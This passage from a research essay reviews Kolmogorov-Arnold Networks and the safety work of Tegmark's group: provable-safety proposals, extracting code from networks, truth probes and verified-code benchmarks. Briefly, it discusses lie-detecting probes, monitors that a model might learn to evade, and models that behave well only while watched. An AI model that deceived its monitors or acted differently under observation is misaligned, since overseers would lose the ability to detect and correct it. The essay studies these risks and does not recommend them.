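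This would help machine learning if the one-variable functions were always smooth, since smooth curves are easy to fit. But in a 1989 paper subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant", Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio pointed out that the theorem does not guarantee smoothness. The curves can be jagged at every scale, like fractals, and a network may then be unable to learn them from examples.

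Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *KAN*. They argued that most functions in science are smooth and consist of a few simple steps, and likened their attitude to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than worst cases. They also allowed more than the theorem's two layers of curves. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has three natural steps: square, take the sine, take the exponential. A three-layer KAN fitted a function of this form with smooth curves, while a two-layer KAN learned some that oscillated wildly and began to overfit when the researchers gave its curves more detail.

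A KAN has a learned curve on each connection where an MLP has a single weight, and its nodes only add. The curve is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly:

φ(x) = w_b b(x) + w_s Σ cᵢBᵢ(x)

Here b is a fixed smooth function, and each Bᵢ is a bump that is nonzero over only a short stretch of the x-axis. Training adjusts the heights cᵢ and the two scale factors the same way it adjusts an MLP's weights. To add detail to the curve, the user can divide the axis into more intervals without restarting training.

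This flexibility requires extra parameters, or adjustable numbers. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) count G + K + 3 parameters for each connection, where G is the number of intervals and K is the degree of the polynomials. With five intervals and cubic polynomials, each connection has 11. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs then has 110,100 parameters in a KAN and 10,100 in an MLP. Liu and colleagues expected to offset the increase because a KAN usually needs far fewer nodes.

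### Reading a formula off a KAN

Suppose a scientist has data generated by exp(sin(πx) + y²) but does not know the formula. She starts with a KAN that has two inputs, five nodes in the middle and one output, which makes 15 curves. During training, a penalty on the size of the curves pushes the unnecessary ones toward zero. The program then removes four of the five middle nodes because they turn out to be useless.

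The three remaining curves look like a sine wave applied to x, a parabola applied to y, and an exponential applied to the sum of those two outputs. The scientist can name these functions herself or ask the program for suggestions. The program then replaces each spline with the named function f in the form c·f(ax + b) + d, because the learned curve may be a shifted or stretched copy of f. Further training adjusts only these constants, and the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision. The program prints 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is the right answer.

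The example suits a KAN perfectly because the formula is a chain of one-variable functions and sums. A formula that contains a product is harder to recognize in a trained KAN. A KAN that learned to multiply used squares, as in the identity above, so a reader has to do some algebra to see that it is multiplying.

Liu and colleagues also tried a problem from physics, in which disorder in a material can trap electrons in place. In one model, the boundary between trapped and mobile electrons is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. The KAN's formula was

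1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

It classified 99% of cases correctly. Dropping the small terms and dividing by 21.06 gives about αE + 2.1λ − 2.6 = 0, which has the right form, but someone who did not already know the answer could not be sure which terms to drop. In a harder model, correctly guessing that one curve was a hyperbolic cosine gave about 97% accuracy, while wrongly guessing that it was a parabola gave 95%, a difference that would be easy to overlook in noisy data.

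The user in these examples, "Alice", is hypothetical. The examples show that a person can get a formula out of a small KAN, which is very hard to do with an MLP, but they don't show how often a working scientist would find the right one.

### The accuracy claims

Liu and colleagues also claimed that KANs are more accurate. They proved that if a function has a smooth representation as a KAN, the error shrinks at least as fast as G^−(K+1), where G is the number of intervals and K is the degree of the pieces. With cubic pieces the rate is G⁻⁴, so doubling the number of intervals should make the error 16 times smaller. Unusually, the exponent does not depend on the number of variables, whereas most methods of fitting curves get much worse as variables are added. In the exp(sin(πx) + y²) example, the measured error fell roughly as G⁻³, so each doubling made it about eight times smaller. The researchers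 attributed the slower rate to a few points with unusually large errors, probably near the boundary.

The theorem is about what a KAN could represent, but training may not find that representation. Dividing the curves into more intervals can also cause overfitting. With 1,000 training examples and 15 curves, the researchers expected overfitting to begin at about 1000/15 ≈ 67 intervals, where the network has as many parameters as examples. The test error was lowest at around 50 intervals.

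Liu and colleagues used both kinds of network to solve Poisson's equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges. A KAN with about 100 parameters had a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about 10,000. They acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair to the MLP, because the exact solution was sin(πx) sin(πy²), the kind of formula that KANs represent well. KANs also had lower errors than MLPs on all 15 special functions tested, which are standard functions in physics that often oscillate. On formulas from the AI Feynman collection, however, the two kinds of network did about equally well on average.

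The knot-theory result attracted attention because it involved a real research problem. A team at Google DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps mathematicians tell knots apart, from 17 of its other properties. Their network, with about 300,000 parameters, was right 78.0% of the time. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%, and the strength of its curves made it easy to see which properties mattered most. But soon after the preprint appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters could reach 80%. DeepMind's network had been much larger than the problem required, so the comparison provides little evidence about KANs. Liu and colleagues added this finding to a later version of the preprint and called it good news for science on personal laptops. They also searched the knot data for other relationships and found three,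 all already known.

Tegmark and his coauthors reported that KANs usually took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. They considered this an engineering problem, since they had not tried hard to make the code efficient.

The researchers described KANs more cautiously as they revised the paper. In the original abstract, which Gunnar_Zarncke (2024), in *KAN*, copied to the forum LessWrong on May 1, they wrote that "much smaller" KANs could match or beat "much larger" MLPs. They later removed both uses of "much" and limited the claim to small-scale scientific tasks. In the ICLR version, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, put interpretability first, recommended KANs "especially when interpretability is desired", and warned readers not to expect the error scaling in every application of machine learning. They still claimed better accuracy in fitting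 functions and solving differential equations, and in the section on knots they still compared the KAN only with DeepMind's oversized network.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs with either the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks from the original KAN paper. With equal computation, the two performed roughly equally well, because splines take many more arithmetic operations than an MLP's fixed function. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. The KANs in the image tests had at most 16 nodes in each hidden layer, which may have been too few for images, but wide layers are hard to use because each KAN connection takes so much computation.

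Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline functions too. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula-fitting task, so most of the KANs' advantage in accuracy came from the splines rather than from putting a separate curve on each connection. The splines hardly helped on images.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether KANs avoid forgetting. Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one. Liu and colleagues had found that a KAN could learn five peaks of a curve one after another without forgetting any, because changing a spline in one place leaves the rest of it unchanged. They cautioned that this might not carry over to realistic tasks. When Yu and colleagues trained networks on three groups of handwritten digits in turn, the KANs ended with 0% accuracy on the first two groups, while an MLP of the same size, about 400,000 parameters, still got 74% and 65%.

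In their critical review *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024, revised September 2025), Hou, Ji and colleagues also credited the gains largely to splines. In the studies they surveyed, KANs took between 1.36 and 100 times as long to train as MLPs. They suggested that KANs do well when the target is smooth, as most formulas are, and badly when it has sharp edges, as photographs do. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues. Hou and colleagues go too far when they complain that the claims about many variables lack a rigorous foundation, since Liu and colleagues did prove their theorem. The theorem's weakness is that it assumes a smooth representation, and nobody knows in advance whether a given function has one.

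Critics also objected to the name. The LessWrong user wecacuee, who had reviewed the paper, called it good but "more hype than substance" and wrote that the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem is "basically unused" in it. The original theorem needs exactly two layers and permits jagged curves, while KANs can have any number of layers and use only smooth curves. Liu and colleagues themselves wrote that they knew of no version of the theorem for deeper networks. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as "inspired" rather than "dictated" by the theorem. That seems right, and the theorem is not evidence that KANs work.

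### Liu's reply and the narrower case

In a blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Liu responded to the charge that KANs are just MLPs. He argued that two networks that can represent the same functions may still differ in how well they train, how well they generalize and how easy they are to interpret, just as a person and a cup are different although both consist of atoms. An MLP connects simple parts in complicated ways, whereas Liu hoped to connect the complicated parts of a KAN simply. He thought the KAN arrangement was closer to how scientists write down laws, but accepted that if KANs are good at science, they must be bad at other things.

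This is a reasonable defense of KANs as a tool for finding formulas. It doesn't rebut the finding that MLPs with splines are just as accurate, but Liu's better argument is about readability. A scientist who wants a formula may be willing to wait ten times as long for a network she can read.

Liu, Tegmark and others made this case in *KAN 2.0* (2024) and in *Physical Review X* in 2025. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), KAN 2.0 added nodes that multiply, so networks no longer need to build products from squares, and a compiler that links networks with formulas. It also added tools for finding conservation laws, under which quantities such as energy stay constant, and Lagrangians, the functions from which physicists derive equations of motion.

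### Where KANs are useful in 2026

Researchers have since tried KANs on many scientific problems. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) covers uses including forecasting satellite traffic, modeling how sand deforms under load and predicting the properties of electrolytes. *SW-KAN* describes a KAN-based method that solved a range of solid mechanics problems more accurately, and in fewer training steps, than similar methods based on MLPs.

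Direct comparisons from 2026 have mixed results. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN. But the KAN was much smaller and trained significantly faster, so although KANs are usually slower, they can avoid this when a small one is good enough. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. Yu and colleagues had found MLPs more accurate on most of their general machine learning datasets, so neither kind of network is reliably better on this sort of data.

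A physics benchmark from November, *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), helps explain why studies disagree. It tested how well networks could find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a field. A KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. When the researchers gave the MLP a different nonlinear function and its best learning rate, the gap shrank to less than 0.0001, and which network was ahead depended on whether they measured training in passes or in seconds.

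The researchers still called KANs the safer default for this problem. KANs used their parameters more efficiently than MLPs in networks with about 400 to 10,000 parameters, and tended to succeed more often when given the same number of passes, though not when given the same amount of time. But many studies leave the MLP's nonlinear function at its default, so some of the advantage they report for KANs may come from comparing them with a poorly tuned MLP.

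## How much does this research contribute to AI safety?

Tegmark argues that his laboratory's work can make AI safe because it is easier to prove things about readable programs than about neural networks. A computer can check a proof that a program will never do a certain thing, but nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a large neural network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed using such proofs to control AI that is more intelligent than people.

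### The plan for provably safe AI

As in Tegmark's Galileo story, the plan begins by training a network and then using other AI tools to rewrite what it learned in a readable form, here ordinary code. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which states in a formal language what the code must and must not do. An AI searches for a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. In the last step, the world's powerful chips would run only code that comes with a valid proof.

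The specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in increasing order and contain the same numbers as the input. A programmer can test the program on a thousand lists, but a proof would show that it meets the specification for every possible list.

Proofs are well suited to controlling an AI smarter than humans because they are much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a 300-line program can check any proof written in the MetaMath system. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, as long as the AI did not write the checker.

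Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished system would usually not be a neural network, because they consider the workings of language models "far too messy" to verify easily. They argue that little would be lost, since the strength of neural networks is in learning, and ordinary code could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. That is plausible for arithmetic, but nobody has shown it for a skill such as translation, which may not be reducible to a short rule.

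They also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any statement true in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence might find it. The argument works for a mathematical description of a computer, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search does not show that a system is unsafe. A real machine can also differ from its mathematical description.

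### Turning a network into code

The group made its most direct attempt at the extraction step a few months later. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory from each item to the next. They then used their program, MIPS, to try to turn each network into a few lines of Python.

One network learned to add two binary numbers. When the researchers plotted 10,000 states of its memory, the points fell into four tight clusters, which represented two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS listed what the network did in each case and searched for short formulas that gave the same results. At each step, the program it found looks at the next two digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. With no incoming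 carry, 1 + 1 therefore gives 0 and carries 1. The researchers then proved by hand, using the verification language Dafny, that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers.

MIPS also borrows an idea from physics. A network's memory can be rotated or stretched without changing its answers if the other weights change to compensate. Training in effect picks one of these equivalent versions at random, and MIPS searches for the simplest one, much as a physicist chooses convenient coordinates. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the code contained unexplained constants such as 198 and 483 until this step was included, after which it stored five numbers and added them up.

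MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when the researchers gave it a short example and three attempts. Thirteen tasks were solved only by MIPS, 11 only by GPT-4 Turbo, and 19 by neither. The researchers had left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they did not claim that MIPS was better than language models at programming. But the result shows that a computer can sometimes extract an algorithm without having seen any human code.

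The failures are more relevant to safety. MIPS failed when noise put a few wrong entries in its list, and when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as some did when finding the most common digit. The largest memory it needed for any task was 81 numbers. The Llama-2 language models that Tegmark's group studied have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers at each layer for each word or word fragment, and nobody has reason to expect all of them to form neat clusters.

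### What linear probes find in language models

With language models, the group tried something easier than extracting a whole program, which was to find out what information a model holds and where. The usual tool is a linear probe. The numbers inside a layer, called activations, form a list a, and the probe predicts some quantity y with a weighted sum:

y ≈ w·a + b

Researchers choose w and b to fit examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

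Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed Llama-2 models the names of about 40,000 places around the world and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. Probes also predicted when historical figures died (0.84), when songs, films and books came out (0.89) and when news headlines appeared (0.75). More complicated probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the models represent this information in a simple form.

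A probe might score well even if the model has no map. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's latitude and still make good predictions. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark hid one country at a time during the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error rose from 7% to 16%, while random guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the hidden country in the right direction but at the wrong position, and they called this only weak evidence for a map.

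In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg asked how much of a probe's R² comes from the text alone. For places worldwide, a predictor that saw only short runs of letters in each name reached 0.61, presumably because a name's spelling is a strong clue to its location. The probe on the largest model scored 0.91, so it still recovered (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of what the letters left unexplained. For New York City, the letters alone gave 0.33 (margin of error 0.29 to 0.37). The probe's 0.36 is within that margin, so it is no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

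Even a probe that passes this test shows only that information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a single neuron that tracked release dates. Fixing it at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written.

### Can a probe tell when a model is lying?

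A probe for truth would be more useful for safety than one for latitude, because it might reveal that a model is asserting something it represents as false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the English meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Garg found that a predictor trained on the wording of the same comparisons got 49% of the translations right, no better than chance, so the wording does not explain the result.

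Marks and Tegmark also considered whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of true text. They trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual sentences. These probes did worse than chance on some negated statements, where the true version is often the unlikely one. For example, the model's top prediction among countries after "The city of Paris is not in" is France.

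They then tried to change whether the model labeled statements true or false. They took the difference between its average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, and added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, this change scored 0.85 in the middle-sized model. The opposite change, from true to false, scored 0.97. Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although those probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as probes based on the difference in averages. A probe can therefore be accurate without finding the direction that the model relies on most.

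Directions from the probes for likely text also changed the verdicts, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, even though those probes were poor at detecting truth. This result remains puzzling, and it shows that a successful intervention does not prove that researchers have labeled a direction correctly.

This is good evidence that the models represent something close to truth, but it is not enough for a lie detector. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed", and they explicitly left deception out of the study. A safety monitor would have to work on an agent's plans and on statements whose truth nobody has checked. It might also have to work on a model that had learned to evade it.

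### From toy circles to real models

A common criticism of the group's work on small networks is that the results may not carry over to large ones. The best reply is *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). In the earlier grokking research, small networks had learned to place numbers on a circle to do modular arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that language models trained on ordinary text also arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. To find these circles, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few patterns from a large dictionary, and then grouped similar patterns.

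Engels and colleagues gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic. When the researchers moved a day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activations with averages, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the models use the circle. They presented the work as a step toward turning the circuits of future models into programs that people can formally verify.

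Later tests suggest that this step is further off than one would expect from the circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model has a circle of months, but it adds six and eight to get 14, using the same machinery as for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could read the month from the circle and do the addition elsewhere. But someone who saw the circle and concluded that the model adds like a clock would have extracted the wrong algorithm.

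Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly toward Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but found that phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of similar size. They also asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway around the circle toward the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The circle therefore seems to consist of seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them.

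Days of the week are discrete, so the same may not be true of continuous quantities. Gupta and colleagues recommend similar tests for other shapes that researchers have found in language models. In a 2025 paper, for example, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models represent numbers on a helix.

### Better proofs still need good specifications

Tegmark and Omohundro also described having a language model write code that a computer can verify, and this approach has advanced much faster than extraction. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, with Tegmark as last author, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked standard language models to write both the code and the proof. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the error messages from each failure. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the programming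 language Rust) and 27% in Lean (a language popular with mathematicians). On the easier task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Most of the tasks required a single function, which is far simpler than an operating system. But AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and this rapid progress makes finding proofs look like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro were right to be optimistic about this step, which they had listed as one of the two hardest, along with generating the code.

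This progress weakens part of the case for the group's interpretability research. If a language model can write verified code directly, nobody needs to extract that code from a network. Extraction would still be valuable for skills such as translation or conversation, which programmers have never managed to write as ordinary code. But those skills have no complete formal specification, and they are far beyond what MIPS can handle.

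Better provers do not help with a bad specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), another benchmark for verified code, describes a specification as a formal "contract" that defines when a program is correct. If a contract for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications by hand and found a few with trivial solutions like this. Some had lost a condition in automatic translation, and in others the human author had left something out. These were short specifications for well-understood tasks, and a rule such as "do not harm people" would be far harder to specify formally.

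The problem is worse when the specification must describe the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety, but proving that a new molecule is harmless would require an accurate formal model of human biology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more general objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. New physics seems a minor worry for locks and computer chips. A more ordinary danger is that the specification omits a well-known risk. For example, a computer that provably admits only users with valid credentials will still admit a thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password.

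Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this. The open problems they list include bounding the error when a formal model stands in for a physical device, detecting every possible form of tampering, and building trustworthy sensors. They also propose starting with narrower goals, such as software that outsiders cannot break into. This is the most convincing part of their plan, because verified code could remove many of the flaws that attackers exploit today, even if no one ever proves a superintelligence safe.

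One version of the plan needs no interpretability. An opaque AI could propose actions, and secure hardware would carry out only those that came with a proof of safety. Safety would then depend entirely on whether people had correctly specified which actions are dangerous.

### Is partial understanding useful?

Interpretability could still help with safety without leading to a proof. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The argument in favor is that safety training and tests of behavior can miss a model that behaves well only while it expects to be watched, and evidence from inside the model might expose it. The survey covers ways to monitor a model's internal state, steer its behavior and edit what it knows. But Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods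 can deal with the serious failures that tests of behavior miss. They also warn that a partial or wrong explanation can create false confidence, and the weekday and month circles show how easily that can happen.

The survey distinguishes "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses partial knowledge for specific safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of how a model works. Some leading researchers have moved toward the pragmatic kind. Neel Nanda, who did the early work on how networks grok modular addition, wrote in late 2025 that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more pragmatic problems. Tegmark's plan needs the ambitious kind, at least for code extracted from networks, because a proof about only part of an algorithm guarantees little. His group's truth probes may be more useful for pragmatic work, where an imperfect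 lie detector could serve as one warning sign among several.

Liu titled a 2023 blog post on grokking "A Good ML Theory is Like Physics", and in his work with Tegmark that has mostly meant simplified models that a person can solve. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, is best known for work more like Kepler's, which found mathematical patterns in measurements. In 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the error fell along a simple curve, a power law, as the models, their training data and the computing power grew. The law did not explain what any model had learned, but it applied to the kind of system that people now worry about, and developers could use it to forecast a larger model's error before building it. Its value for safety is mixed, because developers cannot tell from a forecast of average error which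 dangerous abilities a model will have, and the same curve gave companies a reason to build bigger models.
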